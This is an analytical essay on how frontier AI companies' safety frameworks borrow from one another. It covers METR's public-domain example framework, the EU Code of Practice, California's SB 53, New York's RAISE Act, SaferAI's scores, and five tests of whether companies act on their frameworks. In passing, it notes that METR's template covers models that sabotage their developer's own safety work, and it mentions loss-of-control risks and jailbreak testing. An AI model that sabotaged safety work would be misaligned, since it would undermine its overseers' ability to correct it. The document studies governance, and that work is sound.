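METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is much longer and takes the point of view of an imaginary frontier company. METR released it under Creative Commons Zero, which gives up copyright, so a company can use any sentence without permission or credit. The April 2025 edition came as a PDF and as an editable Word file in English, French and simplified Chinese. The August and November editions no longer list the translations.

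The early edition followed a draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. METR rewrote the framework in August 2025 to fit the final Code and added the requirements of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in November. Both revisions also changed the security rules.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | At least RAND SL3 | Strong security, except for models weaker than one that anybody can download | Much the same as in August |
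| Cyberattacks | SL3 for a model that can attack like a state | SL3 for a model that solves challenges taking an expert eight hours | SL3 at eight hours, SL4 at 40 hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | SL3 | SL3 | SL3, with independent assurance |
| Automated AI research | SL4 or higher | SL3 or higher for projects taking an expert eight hours, or if researchers work more than twice as fast | SL4 or higher for projects taking 40 hours, or if researchers work more than twice as fast |

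"At least SL3" was therefore no longer a general rule, but it remained the minimum for each danger in the table. The new exception makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The rule for AI research dropped from SL4 to SL3 in August and returned to SL4 in November. A company that copied the text between those dates could have accepted SL3 for a model that more than doubled its researchers' speed, though the editions before and after required SL4 for much the same ability. The November edition also kept some of METR's old wording, describing the security for AI research as stopping "most malicious attackers", the phrase METR had used for SL3.

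Much of the April edition came from companies' frameworks. Its threshold for automated AI research combines a "dramatic acceleration" in "effective compute scaling", as in Magic's policy, with "a fraction of human labor costs", as in Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's, and the replacement of "entry-level" researchers, as in Anthropic's. On weapons, METR's phrase "expert-level, interactive guidance" is close to Amazon's "expert-level, interactive instruction". A company that copied METR's draft would therefore have copied parts of five other frameworks, which it may not have read.

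By August, METR had replaced the threshold for AI research with one based on how long a task takes a human expert, which is easier to test. The schedule now included light tests after every doubling of effective compute, the interval OpenAI had chosen in 2023.

The weapons threshold came to depend on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's judgements about their own models. METR noted that each company had taken precautions because one of its models might have reached its own biological threshold. The imaginary company in METR's example framework presumes that any model with similar benchmark results has reached its threshold too, unless later evidence shows otherwise. This gives "significantly" a practical meaning but leaves the judgement to three competitors.

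#### What METR left open

METR left several of the hardest parts blank. A company using the framework has to estimate the probability, left as "…%", that it will pass its highest level of cyber capability within a certain number of months, and explain its testing intervals. For harmful manipulation, METR listed safeguards, such as monitoring for political propaganda, but wrote only "Risk tier: …" where the threshold should be. A company that forgot to fill this in would have safeguards but no threshold for when to apply them.

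In November METR wrote that it did not believe its draft was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the draft if the law did not require a framework. It also warned that the draft might not fully comply with the law. *Published company policies*, METR's index of frameworks, describes both of METR's templates as "illustrative only".

The first of these warnings matters legally for companies that sign the EU Code, because they commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A signatory that adopted METR's text unchanged would be relying on a document that METR itself considers below that standard.

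### From common elements to required contents

METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* prints clauses from the EU Code and SB 53 beneath the company excerpts. The table shows how four topics from the voluntary frameworks appear in the Code and in SB 53.

| Topic | EU Code, July 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | How the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities |
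| Model weights | Enough security to keep the risks from theft acceptable | How it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders |
| Stopping | Decisions to proceed depend on whether the risks are acceptable | How it reviews its tests and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use |
| Accountability | Responsibilities assigned at every level of the company | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |

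The Code is voluntary, and signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 is binding on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The Code is stricter than California's law. If a risk is unacceptable, a signatory may not simply describe its decision process and carry on. It must also send regulators a report on each model before release, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and report serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. California mostly requires a company to explain its own approach, which is less than METR had expected of regulators in 2023.

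SB 53's clause on thresholds shows how a voluntary practice became a legal requirement. Anthropic introduced its numbered levels in September 2023, and a week later METR listed "limits" as the first component of a good policy. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds in May 2024, and that August METR described capability thresholds as common to all three existing policies. SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The idea of catastrophic risk does not by itself suggest several tiers, so the lawmakers were almost certainly describing existing frameworks. They may have known these from METR, from the companies or from the Seoul text. They required companies to address thresholds but let each company decide how many tiers to have and where each one begins.

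SB 53 requires developers to address borrowing in their frameworks. The first topic in its section on frameworks, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), is how a developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The imaginary company in METR's November edition, for example, credits Anthropic and OpenAI for several of its safeguards and RAND for its security commitments. The law gives companies a reason to name their sources that they mostly lacked before, which should make later borrowing easier to trace.

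#### New York and Illinois

State lawmakers have also openly copied one another. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. New York's governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with California's.

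The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share an almost identical sentence. In the California version, lawmakers wrote that they wanted more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" the care that developers take. The New York version replaces "but" with "and", which removes California's implication that transparency is not enough.

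New York also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its own maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law of July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the same firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

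### No known user of the example

No published company framework can be shown to use METR's example text, partly because of timing. All 12 companies in METR's index had published frameworks by March 2025, before the April edition came out, so only their later revisions could have drawn on it.

Microsoft's 2026 revision comes closest to showing reuse of METR's example, because the two share wording on loss of control. But METR took that wording from the EU Code, and Microsoft could have done the same. Better evidence would be wording that METR added itself, such as its scenario of an "elite exploit worm", its definition of mass casualties as more than 100 deaths, or its eight-hour cyber challenges. None of the company thresholds that METR reprinted in December 2025 contains that definition or those challenges. A company may still have used the example privately, as a checklist or a first draft,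 and the licence would not require it to say so.

### For and against templates

The best argument for templates is that most frameworks are poor and copying could improve them. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 34 percent, but calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. A template also saves a small developer from having to work out from scratch which dangers to test for, and includes some that companies tend to leave out. METR's example has a section on models that sabotage the company's own safety work.

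Common headings also make frameworks easier to compare and omissions easier to spot. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets the EU Code's measures beside the frameworks of five companies. Its columns for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework to list because those companies don't have one.

The main objection to reusable texts is that a company can complete a document without making a decision. METR's finished sentences are a bigger problem than its blanks. To fill in a blank, someone at the company has to choose a benchmark score, and an outsider can then ask why it is so high. But a company could decide nothing and hire no testers, and still publish METR's sentence about verifying that "thousands of hours" of attacks cannot find a universal jailbreak.

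SB 53 makes copying riskier for large developers, because it requires them to comply with the frameworks they publish. That should discourage them from carelessly copying firm promises, but it may also encourage them to copy the vaguest commitments they can find, since those are the hardest to break. Stelling and colleagues already found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them.

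## Whether close copying shows adoption or template compliance

A company with few safety staff has good reasons to copy. Working out from scratch which kinds of help with biological weapons are dangerous could take it years, and the result would probably be worse than what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already written. Small hospitals use surgical checklists that larger ones have tested, and nobody takes this as evidence that they are insincere about safe surgery. On this view, copying a threshold is a sensible way to reach adoption, meaning that the framework changes what the company tests, reports, secures or releases.

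The less flattering explanation is template compliance, in which a company copies a framework to meet its pledge but doesn't carry it out. The Seoul signatories promised a document by a certain date, and copying is the easiest way to produce one. Most of the cost of a framework comes later, when the company has to pay testers, secure its servers or hold back a product. A company can stop before then and still have all the headings its critics look for.

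A borrowed sentence looks the same whether a company adopted the practice or only filled in a template, so only evidence from outside the document can separate the two. But the ease of copying can't fully explain why companies publish. Eight of the pledge's 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published nothing by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If copying a document took no effort and the pledge put strong pressure on them, they would presumably have produced one. Either they felt little pressure, or they saw a risk in publishing promises that others could later quote back at them.

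### Three reasons to imitate

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed a theory of why organisations in the same field grow alike in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). A forum post, *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*, quotes their summary. They distinguished three kinds of imitation: coercive, which stems from political influence and the need for legitimacy; mimetic, which is a standard response to uncertainty; and normative, which comes with professionalisation.

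If coercion explains the shared text, frameworks should appear around deadlines and follow the rules of whichever government a company answers to. Many did appear around the Paris summit, and the 2026 revisions by Naver and Microsoft follow Korean and European rules respectively. The Seoul pledge also spread the design of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the pledge as drawing inspiration from them. A company's framework could therefore resemble those three just because the company kept its pledge.

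Mimetic imitation, in which a company copies a leader out of uncertainty, should produce odder text, because the company may copy details without their purpose. Two examples fit this well: Naver's test after a sixfold rise in "performance", which has no natural unit, and Microsoft's "safety buffer", which has no stated margin.

Normative imitation works through people who share training, employers or advisers, so it would lead companies with the same advisers to use the same phrases even if they had never read each other's policies. METR and SaferAI advised G42, and the most distinctive wording in G42's policy also appears in Holden Karnofsky's papers but not in any other company's policy.

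All three kinds of imitation are compatible with sincere use. A law can produce real changes or only paperwork, and a company that copies a leader's checklist may actually follow it. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a later review of this research, notes that many studies treated similarity as a cause of the spread of ideas, when it is only a possible result. Similar frameworks are evidence that an idea has spread, but they don't show whether companies act on it.

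### Why practice may not follow the document

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how an organisation can keep a policy on paper while working in some other way. Society comes to regard certain offices, policies and programmes as proper, and an organisation that has them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. Because they often get in the way, the organisation "decouples" this formal structure from its work. It keeps the structure for show, lets staff do what works in practice, and avoids inspections that would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper but to show "much diversity in actual practice".

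They expected this mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the output. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated its pupils, so schools earn confidence by following accepted forms. Safety frameworks are an extreme case because their intended output is the absence of a catastrophe, and a year without one looks the same whether a company's safeguards were excellent or nonexistent.

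For safety frameworks, the theory therefore predicts vague goals, little inspection and few published results. It doesn't predict fraud, because Meyer and Rowan described orderly organisations whose staff act in good faith and often rely on professional judgement. A company could have a framework that nobody consults and still have security engineers who do excellent work.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested a related prediction, that companies using frameworks to protect appearances should be less open about changes that make them look worse. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions and compared the changes with each company's own account of them. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' accounts failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Ordinary carelessness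 does not explain why the accounts were less clear about weakenings, though it could cause some of the gaps, because the people who write a changelog know only about the changes they intended.

This suggests decoupling, but only indirectly, because Zhu compared documents with announcements and not with practice. A language model also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The companies differ a lot too. Anthropic has published a marked-up text for every revision since version 2.2, so readers can find each weakening themselves, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

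### How the 12 frameworks scored

Copying could still be worthwhile if it gave companies better frameworks. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

Each criterion has a scale from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. They looked only at the frameworks, ignoring test reports and other publications, and assessed whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. The table gives the percentages from the March 2026 edition of the study.

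| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | G42 | Naver | Median of all 12 | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 7 | 16 | 47 |
| Analysing risks | 21 | 28 | 21 | 18 | 7 | 17 | 28 |
| Reducing risks | 41 | 38 | 27 | 24 | 8 | 21 | 54 |
| Governance | 49 | 35 | 11 | 38 | 17 | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | 34 | 33 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 18 | 51 |

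Cohere came last with 8 percent. The scores are for texts from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced some of them. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, which is now at version 3.4.

#### Whether closeness goes with higher scores

Later frameworks that contain the same parts as the first three get higher SaferAI scores. Four of the nine later companies (G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) have at least eight of the nine elements that METR looks for, and they average 20 percent. The other five average 12 percent. Across all nine, the correlation between METR's count and the SaferAI score is about 0.8. But some of this correlation is automatic, because both measures give credit for thresholds, security, testing schedules and conditions for stopping.

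The link nearly disappears if closeness means borrowed wording, numbers or design. The five later companies that borrowed most recognisably (Microsoft, G42, Amazon, Magic and Naver) average 16 percent, and the four that borrowed little average 15. Microsoft, which took the most wording from the first three, scores 18 percent, the median. A framework seems to score higher for covering the same topics as the first three, but not for reusing their wording.

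Two borrowed passages earned high marks. Naver scored 90 percent for the frequency of its tests because of the three-month and sixfold rule it shares with Google DeepMind. G42 also scored 90 percent for its security thresholds, the highest mark of any company. As their example, Stelling and colleagues quote G42's sentence about malicious individuals and organisations, which closely resembles Karnofsky's.

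These marks are reasonable if judged only by the written commitments. But Naver had not named a test to run every three months, and G42's sentence, taken literally, requires protection that RAND considered impossible in 2024. A company can therefore get credit for copying a rule it has no way to follow. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

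G42's promise of a yearly external audit also scored 90 percent. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to deliver.

#### Whether the originals are worth copying

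How well a copy scores depends on which framework the company copies. A full copy of Anthropic's version 2.2 would score nearly twice the median of 18 percent, while a full copy of Google DeepMind's version 3.0 would score only two points above it. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 51 percent, still only about half of what SaferAI thinks a mature industry should achieve.

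Copying would help most in governance, where combining the companies' best practices would score 75 percent, against a median of 20. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long used risk officers, board committees and internal audits, so a small AI company can copy arrangements that people already know how to run. In risk analysis, combining the best practices would score only 28 percent. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks, so there is no good example to copy.

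The original frameworks also change, sometimes for the worse. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in version 3.0, but Stelling and colleagues found them less precise than before. For models that accelerate AI research, version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, whereas version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". A company that had copied version 2.0 and never updated it would now have a clearer threshold than Google DeepMind.

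### Five tests of adoption

If a framework guides what a company does, there should be evidence of it outside the document, and five kinds of evidence are reasonably easy to look for.

A threshold with a named evaluation is some evidence of adoption, because the company has accepted that a particular result would count as crossing it. Published results let outsiders see how close a model came. Deadlines are a good test because the company chooses them and outsiders can easily check whether it met them. Revisions matter because a company that uses its framework will find faults in it, as Anthropic did when its tests finished late, while an unused document can stay the same for years. A delayed or altered release is the strongest evidence of the five, because it costs the company money.

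The table applies these tests to G42, Naver, Zhipu, xAI and Anthropic. xAI borrowed little from the first three policies, so it can be used to check whether companies that write their own rules follow them more faithfully. "None known" means that no public evidence has come to light, which doesn't prove that nothing happened.

| Test | G42 | Naver | Zhipu | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
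| Thresholds tied to named evaluations | Partly: a leaderboard covered similar dangers, with no known pass mark | No capability thresholds | No framework | Yes, for dishonesty and for refusing restricted questions | Partly: a list of self-copying tasks in 2023, but mostly thresholds in words |
| Results published against them | None known | None known | Cyberattack scores, but no threshold to compare them with | Partly: Grok 4 launched without the promised report | Yes, regularly |
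| Own deadlines met | First yearly report on time; no audit known | Framework early; no quarterly results known | Missed the Seoul deadline | Only a draft by the Seoul deadline | One round of tests three days late, which it disclosed |
| Revisions that respond to events | No second version known | Yes, but loss of control dropped without explanation | Nothing to revise | Specific thresholds removed without explanation | Yes, with reasons, though some promises became weaker |
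| Release delayed or changed | None known | None known | GLM-5.3's weights held back for two weeks | None known | Mythos restricted; later releases paused |

#### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic wrote the first framework and has the best record. The Future of Life Institute credits it with solid evaluations and industry-leading transparency, but asks it to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public.

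It is harder to show that the framework caused the restriction. Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks in October 2024, so its staff may have restricted Mythos based on their own judgement rather than a written rule. Outside pressure can also change a release. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. Anthropic lost that release too, but this is not evidence that it follows its own policy.

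Precautions against biological weapons are better evidence. METR noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took them once a model might have reached the company's own threshold. Taking precautions at that point is the part of the first three policies most worth copying.

xAI passes the first test more clearly than Anthropic and does badly on most of the others. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

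A revision that closely follows an event can therefore still be a bad sign. If the thresholds were wrong, xAI could have explained why, but it published no account of the change. Writing its own rules also did not make xAI more likely to keep them. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

#### G42, Naver and Zhipu

G42 and Naver have both changed how they work by strengthening their internal reviews, but those reviews are not among the parts of their frameworks that they visibly copied. G42 has not publicly assigned its borrowed levels to any named model. Naver has dropped its borrowed testing interval and is not known to have published any results from that testing.

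The copied passages look like template compliance, with some adoption elsewhere. But perhaps neither company had a model that came close to the dangerous capabilities those passages cover. If so, neither had a reason to delay a release, however seriously it took its framework.

Zhipu fails most of the tests because it has no framework to apply them to, but it passes the last and hardest one. Evidently, a company can publish a framework or take a costly precaution without doing the other. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), but Zhipu had still not published one by mid-2026.

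### What a comparison of texts cannot show

Companies may do more than they publish, especially in security, where details could help a thief. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It also has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues face the same problem with frameworks, so they may underrate a company that does careful work but writes little, or overrate one that writes detailed promises and ignores them.

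Companies' record on earlier promises gives some reason to suspect template compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept previous voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, and worst on the security of model weights. Yet the best frameworks are most precise about security, scoring up to 74 percent for their measures against theft and only 40 percent for their safeguards against misuse. Precise wording about security is therefore weak evidence of good security, although secrecy may explain some of the poor record.

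Independent reviews could reveal more about whether a company follows its framework than any comparison of wording. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for them because outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks, and it names Anthropic and G42 as companies that have promised such reviews. However, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. A company with an undemanding framework could easily pass such a review.

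California's law adds a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. Enforcement cases could eventually reveal evidence about companies' practices that they would never publish themselves. These cases would provide little evidence about G42 or Naver unless the law covered those companies.

There are also only nine later companies with published frameworks, so a single company can change the result. Without G42, the average score of the companies that borrowed most recognisably falls from 16 percent to 14, below the 15 percent of those that mostly devised their own approach. The table of five tests supports general conclusions even less, because it includes one company with no framework and only two non-Western companies that have one. It can show that copying and practice don't always go together, but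 not how often they differ or what G42 or Naver would have done if they had written every sentence themselves.
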